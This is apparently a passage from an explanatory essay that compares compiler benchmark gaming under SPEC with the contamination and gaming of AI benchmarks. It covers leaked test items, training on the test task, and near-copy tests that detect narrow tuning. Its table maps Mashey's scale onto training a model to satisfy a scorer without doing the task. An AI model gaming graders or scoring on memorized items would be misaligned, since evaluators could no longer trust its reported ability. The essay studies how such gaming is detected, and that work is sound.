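SPEC's average limits how much a vendor can gain from any one program, and a large AI test similarly limits the gain from a single leaked item. Leaking one of GDPval's 1,320 tasks can raise a model's score by at most 0.08 percentage points.

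But AI test items tend to leak together, because they are usually stored together. Suppose a model would pass a share $p$ of the items without a leak, that it trains on a file containing a share $e$ of them, and that this turns a share $q$ of its failures on those items into passes. Its score becomes

$$S = p + e\,q\,(1 - p)$$

The number of items doesn't appear in the formula. A model that would have scored 50% will score 60% if the file contains the whole test and training on it turns a fifth of the failures into passes, whether the test has 200 items or 20,000. A bigger test can be worse, because its smaller margin of error makes the false gain look more certain.

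Averaging scores from several tests doesn't correct for leaks if all the tests have leaked. For example, training a small model on copies of six benchmarks could raise its average score across them.

The shortcuts differ in how much effort they take. Compiler engineers' work on eqntott's comparison routine did not speed up the spreadsheet program, whereas training on a longer file of test items takes hardly any more effort than training on a short one. Mercor published all 480 APEX-Agents tasks, each with a rubric listing what the scorer looks for, so a model trained on the full set could learn the marking scheme for every task at once. The RLI's makers keep 230 of their 240 projects private to reduce this risk.

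When many tasks share a scorer, their scores can also rise together. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its formatting, for example by turning each page into an image and looking at it. The model's win rate rose by five percentage points, although no task had leaked. Clients also benefit from tidy documents, so this gain is at least partly deserved. But a developer could also train a model to produce whatever graders tend to like, which would raise scores across the whole test in the same way.

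### Whether realism predicts usefulness

A model that does 39% of tasks as well as a professional doesn't save 39% of the professional's time, because someone has to check its work and redo the failures. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the total time per task as

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's time, $R$ is the time a person needs to review the result, $w$ is the model's win rate, and $H$ is the time the person would need to do the task alone. On the published tasks, $H$ averaged 404 minutes and $R$ averaged 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person, so $M$ was under five minutes. But GPT-5's win rate was 39%, which brings the total to about 360 minutes and makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, and using it would have taken longer than working alone.

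By this formula, a model has to win about 28% of the time to be worth trying. A perfect model would make the professional 3.6 times as fast if the reviews stayed as thorough. The calculation leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that a reviewer misses. It also assumes that people redo failed work from scratch, when they might be able to correct it.

In a randomized trial published in July 2025, METR tested how AI tools affected the speed of 16 experienced developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they knew well, and METR decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

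The trial was small and used models from early 2025, and experts working on familiar code probably have less to gain from AI than most programmers. But it shows that AI can do well on realistic coding tests and still slow programmers down, and that users' own impressions are a poor check on whether it does.

METR then ran a second trial with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Neither result rules out zero effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30–50% of those in the trial said they had held back tasks for that reason. Like the tests,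 the trial therefore missed some of the work it was supposed to sample, presumably the tasks on which AI helped most.

Neither trial compared many models' scores with the time each model saved, which would directly check whether a realistic test predicts usefulness. Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, the RLI and APEX-Agents to accompany real usefulness, but they base this on the nature of the tasks, not on usage data. They also expect high scores to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more of their time delegating and checking. This is consistent with the GDPval formula, in which reviewing takes up a growing share of the total as the win rate rises.

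Epoch AI has tested models against its own standards as an employer. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that the organisation's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks in October 2026. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. A model that earns 65% of the marks may still be a very useful assistant, but even the model with the best general score could not do this work unaided, although GPT-6 Astra had by then nearly saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

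### The case for narrow tests

Realistic tests are expensive to run. Grading one model on GDPval's 220 published tasks takes about 2,000 hours of professional time, because each task needs nine comparisons and each comparison takes more than an hour. The RLI needs up to about 140 hours of evaluation per system, and this will probably grow as mistakes become harder to spot. METR's scoring is automatic, but *BRIDGE* (2026) points out that its method needs a separate timing study with people for each new benchmark. By contrast, Eriksson and colleagues note that developers value ordinary benchmarks as cheap, quick checks to run regularly during training.

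A narrow test is also easier to repeat. A mathematics problem with a fixed answer stays the same over time, whereas more than half of GDPval's tasks involve research on the live web. Brand and Burnham found two public tasks whose sources were already unavailable. About 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

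Narrow tests also make failures easier to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues had to read evaluators' comments to learn why systems failed. They found corrupted files in 17.6% of the AI deliverables, which may be due more to the software around the model than to a lack of skill at the work. Irregular's short exercises test skills separately. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on exercises in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored almost the same on evading detection, at 52% and 51%. Zero Energy had no defenders, so its results provide little evidence about evasion.

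The same exercises also show that narrow tests can miss large differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had similar scores on simulated network attacks, 94% and 100%. But on Zero Energy, where a model has to find its own route through a whole network, Sol failed every time, while Astra succeeded in every completed run.

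## Rules on how a score may be earned

A benchmark made of realistic tasks still needs rules on how far developers may prepare for them. SPEC used real programs, but compiler teams still tuned their products to a few lines of one of them, eqntott. SPEC therefore has rules on which kinds of tuning may count towards a score. AI testing has few such rules, partly because outsiders can check what a compiler did to a program much more easily than what a developer taught a model.

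### Mashey's scale

In the 1996 post that described the i860 string trick, Mashey sorted tuning practices into seven steps, from sensible to dishonest:

1. A tester compiles the benchmark with a simple optimization setting, as many programmers do with their own code.
2. The tester studies where the program spends its time, picks compiler options to suit it, and rewrites the code if the benchmark's rules allow that.
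3. Compiler engineers use the benchmark to find places where their compiler produces slow code, and fix them.
4. The engineers add an option that turns on a new optimization. They may have written it for one benchmark, but it has general uses.
5. They add an optimization aimed so precisely at the benchmark that it does little for other programs. Mashey put the eqntott and i860 tricks here.
6. The compiler recognizes the benchmark itself. One Fortran compiler searched its input for the name "DONGARRA". If it found the name, it assumed that the program was Linpack, Jack Dongarra's benchmark, and produced perfect code for it.
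7. The compiler produces wrong code that the benchmark happens to get away with, like the 68010 compiler whose version of Dhrystone crashed when a tester moved a string.

Mashey approved of using benchmarks to find general weaknesses in a compiler, and he didn't count the general compiler advances that undermined Dhrystone 1.1 and matrix300 as gaming. He objected to optimizations that help only the benchmark, though he admitted that the line between those and a compiler recognizing the benchmark outright was fuzzy. Some vendors refused to use tricks they knew about, while others used every one they could find.

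He also thought that a benchmark could gradually become less useful without anyone doing anything outrageous. If enough engineers spend enough time on the same small body of code, they will find gains that do little for other software. Rules against particular tricks can slow this down but can't prevent it.

### Base and peak

SPEC introduced its main restriction on tuning while its 1992 suites were in use. Vendors had been using arcane compiler optimizations to reach their best scores, and Tech Monitor reported that SPEC had adopted parts of a Hewlett-Packard proposal to limit this. A vendor could still publish its best score, called peak, but also had to publish a second score, called base, earned under tighter restrictions. SPEC said the new rules were an attempt to stop vendors applying "all sorts of esoteric compiler technology" to a benchmark meant to be generally applicable.

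The 2026 suites still use both scores. For peak, the tester may choose different compiler options for each program. For base, the tester must use the same compiler and options, in the same order, for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language. SPEC approves exceptions mainly for programs that would otherwise not run. Suppose an option makes one program 20% faster and another in the same language 10% slower. The tester can turn it on for just the first program in peak, but has to use it for both or neither in base.

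SPEC intends base to show the speed available to someone who cares about performance but doesn't want to tune each program separately. It therefore also bans options that make the compiler assume something it hasn't verified about a program, such as that two parts of the program never use the same memory. If the assumption is false, the program may crash or give wrong answers, so a careful programmer would check it before using such an option.

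Peak also allows feedback-directed optimization. The tester compiles a program, runs it while recording which paths it takes, and then compiles it again using the record. SPEC supplies a training input for the recorded run and a different input for the timed run, so that the compiler can't prepare for the exact decisions in the timed run. AI developers separate training data from test data for the same reason. SPEC's licensees have both inputs, so the separation depends on SPEC's tools, which select the training input automatically, and on testers following the rules.

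Vendors may publish base scores alone. They can't publish a peak score on SPEC's website without a base score. If they publish a peak score alone elsewhere, they have to supply the base score on request.

### Disclosure without an auditor

SPEC requires testers to disclose enough for someone else to reproduce a public result. That includes the configuration file, every setting that differs from the default, and an explanation of what each compiler option does. The hardware and software must be on general sale within three months of publication, so a vendor can't use a compiler that customers will never get. If a vendor tests a pre-release system and then learns that the finished product will score more than 1.75% lower, the vendor must publish a new result.

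SPEC encourages vendors to submit results to a committee for peer review before publication, but vendors can publish unreviewed results elsewhere. Any SPEC member can then request the raw file behind the score, which must be available within ten working days. In SPEC's example, a company claims a score of 1,000. A competitor requests the file, learns that the machine used 50 chips, and can then advertise that its own machine scored 999 with 25 chips.

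SPEC admits that it has no independent auditor for these suites and assumes that testers are honest. Competitors make this assumption safer, because they have a motive to look for violations and can buy the same machine and compiler, repeat the test and examine the machine code. If they find a problem, SPEC can require a new test or declare the result non-compliant.

These powers come from the licence that every tester accepts. When some engineers complained in 1996 about paying $300 for the suite, Mashey answered that licensees agree to follow the rules, and that this would be hard to maintain if copies were circulating.

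### What counts as a benchmark special

Enforcing a ban on benchmark specials requires a way to recognize them. SPEC wrote four tests for this for the 2026 suites, labelled A to D. It describes A and B as objective and C and D as subjective.

Under test A, a method is a benchmark special if any of these is true:

- It detects the benchmark from information specific to SPEC, such as a program's name or file path.
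- The compiler contains parts of the benchmark's source code, input or output, or its own translated version of the program.
- It depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation.

SPEC makes an exception for choosing compiler options by trial and error. A tester may try hundreds of combinations on the suite and keep the fastest, even though that choice also depends on the benchmark results.

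A method passes Test B if someone shows that it helps other software, by making at least one independently written piece of a real program more than 1.75% faster. They run that code ten times with the method on and ten times with it off, and compare the medians so that one unusually fast or slow run has little effect. The program must be widely used for practical work and must not have been altered to resemble a SPEC program.

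If only A applies, the method is a special. If only B applies, it isn't. If both or neither apply, the committee turns to C and D. Test C lists signs of a special, such as conditions so specific that a real program would hardly ever meet them. Test D lists signs of a general method:

- It applies to a common class of programs, as loop unrolling does.
- It speeds up significantly different pieces of code, including other SPEC programs.
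- It produces a gain above 1.75% in some program, even one written only as a demonstration, though a real program counts for more.
- Any fixed numbers built into it are close to the best choice for at least one real program.
- The maintainers of a community compiler have accepted it.

Some of Mashey's examples would be easy to classify. Searching for "DONGARRA" would fall under test A if Linpack were a SPEC program, and cache blocking would pass test B. The code for eqntott's comparison routine is harder to classify. If a compiler used the method only on code that closely matched the routine, the committee would probably have to weigh test C against test D, and Click and Glew could each have found support in those tests.

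Test B is also fairly easy to pass, because it takes only one example, which can be a small part of a program. If that part accounts for a tenth of the run time, a 1.75% speed-up there makes the whole program less than 0.2% faster. A method could pass this way and still triple the speed of a SPEC program. Test B therefore rules out methods that help only the benchmark, but it doesn't limit how far the gain on the benchmark may exceed the gain on other software.

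### The Intel compiler and xalancbmk

An Intel compiler targeted 523.xalancbmk_r, a program in SPEC's 2017 suite that converts XML documents into other formats. SPEC ruled that the compiler's change had "narrow applicability" and added a note to more than 2,600 results, mostly for Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*.

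The same article cites an estimate by the website Phoronix that the optimization could add 9% to the overall integer score. That score covers ten programs, so one program would have to run about 2.4 times as fast to raise it by 9% ($1.09^{10} \approx 2.4$). A server made by xFusion had a published score of 282 and a ratio of 449 on xalancbmk. If it benefited by the full 9%, its ratio without the optimization would have been about 190 and its score about 259.

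ServeTheHome compared two servers whose Intel processors had almost identical cores. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk, for which its compiler no longer had the optimization. The machines differed in other ways, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but the one slower result is hard to explain without the compiler.

SPEC stopped publishing results that used the optimization but kept the old ones on its website for historical reference. It didn't recalculate them, so xFusion's page still lists the score as 282. SPEC first published that result in April 2023, and the version with the note is dated January 2024. By the time SPEC added its notes, Intel had already removed the optimization from its compiler. Peer review and disclosure led to a public correction, but only after buyers could rely on the scores for months.

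The xFusion result was also a base score. The server's testers had used the same options for all the C++ programs, as the rules require, but the compiler could still treat one of those programs differently. The base rules limit what testers can do with a compiler's options, but they can't stop the compiler's makers from building an optimization for a particular benchmark program into the ordinary settings, so SPEC needs a separate ban on such optimizations.

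### MLPerf

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, builds directly on SPEC's approach to time machine-learning hardware. Its training benchmarks measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality, and its inference benchmarks measure how quickly a system runs an already trained model.

MLPerf has two divisions. In the closed division, entrants must use the same model, or a mathematically equivalent version, so that differences in speed come from the hardware and the software that runs on it. In the open division, they may change the model. As with SPEC, entrants must disclose their systems and publish their benchmark code, and competitors review the results before release. The rules also ban software that detects the benchmark or stores answers for reuse. One check has been to send the same input repeatedly and see whether the system becomes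 suspiciously fast.

These rules work because MLPerf tests hardware and can hold the model constant. A test of AI capability can't do that, because it tests the model itself. Most of the preparation happens in training, before the tester sees the model.

### The same scale for training

Mashey's scale has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Tuning a compiler | Preparing an AI model |
|---|---|
| Use a simple optimization setting | Test the released model with standard prompts and software |
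| Choose options for each program | Choose prompts, tools and budgets for each test |
| Fix general weaknesses that a benchmark reveals | Train the model more broadly in a skill it lacks, such as algebra |
| Add an option prompted by one benchmark | Train on the test's format, or on text chosen to resemble its items |
| Add an optimization that helps only the benchmark | Train on close imitations of the items, with little gain elsewhere |
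| Recognize the benchmark | Train on the items and their answers |
| Produce wrong code that the benchmark accepts | Train the model to satisfy the scorer without doing the task |

A developer can unintentionally train a model on test items or teach it to exploit a scorer, so the comparison is closer for the effects of these practices than for the blame developers deserve.

Many common practices fall in the middle of the table. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives several examples. Qwen's developers added instructions and responses to the early training data, which had traditionally been ordinary text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question-answering tasks. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams used benchmark scores to choose between different mixtures of data, much as SPEC's testers try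 different compiler options. Repeated scoring on the same held-out items can pass information about them to a model even if they never enter its training data, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more systematic method. The researchers ranked a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, then trained a small classifier to recognize the top tenth. They used it to score the whole collection and by default kept the best-scoring 10% of the text. Whether this counts as general improvement or narrow tuning depends on the benchmarks, because text that resembles a wide range of tests may well be useful for many other purposes, while text that resembles one test is more likely to help only with that test.

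### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call all these practices training on the test task, as opposed to training on the test data. They don't regard it as misconduct, and they doubt that anyone could detect or ban it reliably. They propose instead to give every model the same task-specific training before comparing scores. Like SPEC's base score, this method treats all competitors the same, but it does so by giving them the same tuning rather than by taking individual tuning away.

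They tried it on 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They split the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, and fitted this formula to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computation used to train it, and $r$ is the score it would get by guessing. Once $\log C$ passes $c_e$, scores rise above $r$ at a rate set by $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same amount of computation.

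On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the advantage was about 7 percentage points, and on GSM8K it was 19. They then trained all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The advantage almost disappeared:

| Test | Gap before the extra training (points) | Gap after it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
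| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last two rows help to separate practice with the format from memorized answers. The usual versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag are scored by checking which of four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation of the text, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage in this form. The gap appeared only when the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one. If the newer models had memorized the answers, they should have done better in the original form too. When the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, the gap shrank to less than one point.

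The researchers also reproduced the gap deliberately. They gave some of the older models extra training, which raised their scores by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K compared with the same models without it. The difference disappeared when both groups received the extra training.

This is good evidence that much of the apparent progress on these tests came from preparation, though some of that preparation may still have been useful. Being good at multiple-choice questions has few uses outside tests, but a model that solves more school mathematics problems is better at something people may want, even if an older model could have learned to do the same. The original score therefore matters to someone who uses the model without training it further.

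In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) similarly distinguish a model's performance as released from its potential after further training. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured how well each pair of benchmarks agreed using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When every model received the same training before the test, the average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then agreed on the order of 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

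More agreement doesn't necessarily mean better rankings. The largest of these models had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and after the extra training the rankings largely followed how much computation was used to train each model. The method may be less useful to buyers choosing between leading models of similar size. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks with anomalies, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve with training, which may have made the results look more consistent.

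Equal preparation can also confirm that a difference is real. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a model whose training data was filtered to keep it from learning about dangerous biology. The model scored lower than an unfiltered one on a multiple-choice test of the subject, but the filter might also have removed practice with multiple-choice questions. The researchers gave both models about 99,000 documents of such practice, and the filtered model still scored significantly lower. The paper concludes that the filtered model lacked the knowledge, as intended.

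The method is hard to apply because many benchmarks no longer come with training data, and some companies don't let outsiders train their models further. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids the first problem by using reinforcement learning, which needs no training set, and reports similar improvements in agreement. But testers still have to be able to change each model. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies for restricting this and hope that demand for such comparisons will encourage them to allow it. Until they do, testers can't use the method to compare the best closed models.

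### What AI testers have to disclose

AI testers have guidance on disclosure, but no rules as binding as SPEC's. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. In the draft, NIST asks evaluators to define what they want to measure and to choose benchmarks that fit. It acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and describes their adoption as voluntary. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from Princeton, urged NIST to treat reliability as a goal in its own right, because accuracy alone isn't enough.

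NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has also published a best-practice document. It doesn't cover how to build tests or interpret their results, and it leaves the special problems of testing agents to other guides, including NIST's.

NIST has gone further than SPEC on statistical uncertainty. SPEC uses the median of three runs or the slower of two, which guards against a lucky run but doesn't measure how the score would change with different programs. Mashey thought it silly to argue over SPEC scores to three significant digits, and wanted people to treat them as ranges. In a separate publication, NIST recommends a statistical model that often gives a more precise estimate of the uncertainty in AI scores, and demonstrates it with 22 AI models on three benchmarks.

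Much of what SPEC requires would be easy to copy. A developer can publish the prompts, the software around the model, the spending limit and the number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that these details matter. A test's owner could use a licence to require developers to publish them, as SPEC does, but this would be difficult for tests that anyone can already download.

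Training data are harder to check. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should report train-test overlap (how much of a test was in the model's training data). They found that most models had no public figures on overlap, and that outsiders couldn't measure it without access to the training data.

Developers who want to report overlap can search for it. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), researchers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. But they checked only the tasks used for this training, which is a much smaller job than checking all the data a model has been trained on.

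### Why training is harder to inspect than compiling

When a compiler skips work or recognizes a program, the evidence is in the machine code. Mashey noted that reading this code was sometimes the only way to know what was going on, and that rival compiler writers examined it "with ferocious care". Trained models can't be checked in a comparable way, because all the training data together shape a model's parameters, and nobody can tell from them which documents enabled it to answer a question. Outsiders also can't see the parameters of most leading models.

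SPEC's test B also depends on being able to switch an optimization off. An engineer can compile a program with and without the optimization and compare the running times. To do the same for a set of training examples, a developer would have to train a second model without them. Researchers can do this with small models, as Singh did with adapters, but repeating the full training of a leading model for every suspicious set of examples would be far too expensive.

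A developer's own report of overlap between its training data and a test would rest on trust more than a SPEC result does. SPEC also assumes honest testers, but competitors can repeat a result they doubt. They can check an overlap figure only indirectly, through the model's answers, for example by seeing whether its score falls on near-copies of the test.

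## Checking for narrow tuning with near-copies of a test

Outsiders who can't inspect how a developer trained a model can still change the test slightly and see whether the score drops. Compiler engineers did this in the 1990s, when they suspected that some compilers treated SPEC's programs specially. AI researchers now do something similar, although a drop is harder to interpret for a model than for a compiler.

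### Programs that were almost eqntott

In his 1995 account of how compilers had sped up eqntott's comparison routine, Weicker warned against judging a compiler by its benchmark result alone, because a generally useful optimization could produce an unusually high SPECratio, or even machine code that looked handwritten. He suggested asking whether the compiler still produces correct code for all other programs, and whether it also speeds up programs that are similar but not identical to the benchmark.

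To check a compiler for narrow tuning, an engineer writes a program that is "almost the benchmark", compiles it, and compares the result with the code for the original. A compiler with a general method should treat both programs alike. If the compiler only recognizes the benchmark's exact code, it won't apply its shortcut to the altered version. If its matching is too loose, it may apply the shortcut where it isn't valid and produce wrong answers. Weicker considered this kind of testing more of an art, presumably because the engineer has to guess which changes will expose a narrow trick.

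He pointed readers to some test programs that Christopher Glaeser of Nullstone had written for eqntott. In *Nullstone Compiler Test Suite*, Allison (1994) described the company's product as several thousand small programs for evaluating optimizing compilers. Glaeser (1996) announced two more tests for eqntott in *EQNTOTT-specific optimizers revisited*.

One near-copy uses a wider range of input values than the benchmark does. Suppose a compiler optimization is correct only when every value is 0, 1 or 2. It replaces the routine's checks for a 2 with a faster operation that keeps only the last binary digit, which turns 2 into 0 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. But this would also turn 3 into 1, so the program would wrongly treat 3 and 1 as equal. A benchmark with no 3s would not expose the mistake.

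The other test changes where the rows of 16-bit values start in memory. Some processors can load 32 bits at once only from an address that is a multiple of four, and a row of 16-bit values may start halfway between two such addresses. A well-designed compiler adds code to handle such rows. If a compiler produces code that works only for the benchmark's layout, the program fails the test.

Both tests check for correct answers and don't measure speed. They would have been useful to SPEC, whose own input had failed to expose the bug Intel announced in its compiler the same month. Glaeser stood to gain commercially from doubts about compilers, but he published the tests' source code, so anyone could check his work.

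### Measuring the gap

For an AI model, the counterpart is a near-copy test, a set of new items that match the old ones in kind and difficulty. If the model passes a share $p_o$ of $n_o$ old items and $p_n$ of $n_n$ new ones, the gap and its standard error are

$$G = p_o - p_n, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n_o} + \frac{p_n(1-p_n)}{n_n}}$$

Suppose each test has 1,000 items, and a model passes 82% of the old items and 78% of the new ones. The gap is four points, and its standard error is $\sqrt{0.1476/1000 + 0.1716/1000}$, or about 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 7.5 points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could be anywhere from trivial to large. A two-point gap on the same tests could easily be due to chance.

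Testing many models makes false alarms more likely. If none of 20 models has a true gap, one will still cross the usual 5% threshold by luck, on average.

The standard error also covers only chance differences in which items ended up in each test. It doesn't account for the possibility that the new items are harder, which would lower the scores even of models that nobody had tuned to the old test. Adding more items wouldn't fix this.

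### New photographs for ImageNet

For almost a decade, researchers had compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Many had tuned their models on the same test images, so the scores might have depended on those particular pictures. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 images (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, then paid online workers to pick out those that showed a given object.

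Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model on the old test went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and a straight line described the relationship well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

Each extra point on the old test therefore went with 1.11 points on the new one. Later gains should have shrunk on new images if they came from fitting models to the old ones, so this is good evidence that progress on ImageNet was real. Tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

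Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were harder. They built three versions of the new test from the same pool of photographs, using the share of workers who had picked each image as a guide to how easy it was:

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who picked an image | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 |
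| At least 70% of workers picked the image | 85% | −3.2 |
| The images that most workers picked | 93% | +2.1 |

All three versions had correct labels, but the choice of images changed average accuracy by about 14 points, more than the drop to be explained.

The workers had picked the original images 71% of the time, so the matched version should have been no harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why it was. Only about ten workers had rated each image, so a confusing image could look clear by chance. The Flickr pool contained more confusing images than ImageNet did, so more of them got into the new test this way. When the team showed each image to 40 workers, the workers picked the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones only 80.7%. After correcting for this, they estimated that just 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained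 unexplained, give or take 1.5, which means that the attempt to match the tests had created most of the gap.

### A second GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, made a near-copy of GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. People wrote the new problems without AI, and others solved them independently to check the answers. The researchers matched the number of steps the problems needed to GSM8K's, then discarded some problems so that the answers were also about as large. The final set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

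They also checked the matching with people. Those asked to spot the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. When 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, they averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new problems seemed no harder.

Some models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, far more than chance would explain with tests of this size. Most of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had memorized part of it. Models whose scores dropped could still do mathematics, as Phi-2 lost six points but solved more than half of the new problems.

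### Finding a comparison group

The usual way to account for harder items in the new test is to give both tests to people or models that had no chance to prepare for the old one. Suppose a model's score falls by eight points and the score of an unprepared comparison model falls by five. The new items are probably harder, and only the remaining three points suggest that the first model was tuned to the old test. If each fall has a standard error of 1.8 points, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, or somewhat less because both models answered the same items. A three-point difference would then be too small to show whether the first model was tuned.

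Each comparison group has a weakness. People can't have memorized the test, but they may find different things hard. Recht and colleagues also made a new version of CIFAR-10, a test with much smaller images, and found that the new images hardest for models were not significantly harder for people on average. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models that predate GSM8K, and found almost no difference between their scores on the old and new problems. However, these models solve so few of the problems that their scores could not have dropped much.

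Other current models are easier to find for comparison, but developers may have tuned them to the old test too. The comparison models should also be about as good as the suspected model, because harder items don't affect all models equally. On a near-copy of CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points and the weakest lost 12.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared models with others that had similar GSM8K scores.

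### Recent near-copies

The models in those two studies are now old, and newer studies often edit existing items, which is cheaper than commissioning new ones. Even light edits can affect scores. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two small models lost accuracy on questions from the science test ARC just because the questions were reworded.

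Editing items can also make them harder by accident. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) took 100 GSM8K problems and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. It reported that scores dropped consistently across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Fifty versions of one problem tend to be easy or hard together, so 5,000 edited items provide much less information than 5,000 separate problems. The new versions also contained larger numbers, the kind of difference that Zhang and colleagues had tried to remove from GSM1k. Allowing for the larger numbers made the change insignificant in half of the remaining cases.

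GSM8K is now too easy to reveal much about good models. *VeRA* (2026) describes a system that turns problems into small programs that generate fresh versions. Fresh versions of GSM8K problems lowered the score of only one of 16 models. On fresh versions of AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics competition, MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, twice the average for the group, and GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth. Even if the average loss was entirely due to the fresh problems being harder, about 14 points of MiniMax M2's loss would remain unexplained. MiniMax M2 also had the largest drop on AIME 2025, so bad luck is a less likely explanation.

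Researchers have begun to make near-copies of coding tests as well. MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo released in October 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the projects' public code, so an ordinary copy of a project shouldn't contain them. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran two models on both the original and the changed tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the changed versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

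With only 89 tasks, the standard error of each drop could be as high as six or seven points, though it is probably lower because the tasks are paired and the models attempted each one several times. So the drops are probably real. But the two models' scores fell by similar amounts, so we can't rule out from the scores alone that the changes made the tasks harder.

A new edition that its makers meant to be harder illustrates the problem. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1, and the grading is stricter. Every model that Cognition listed did worse:

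| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
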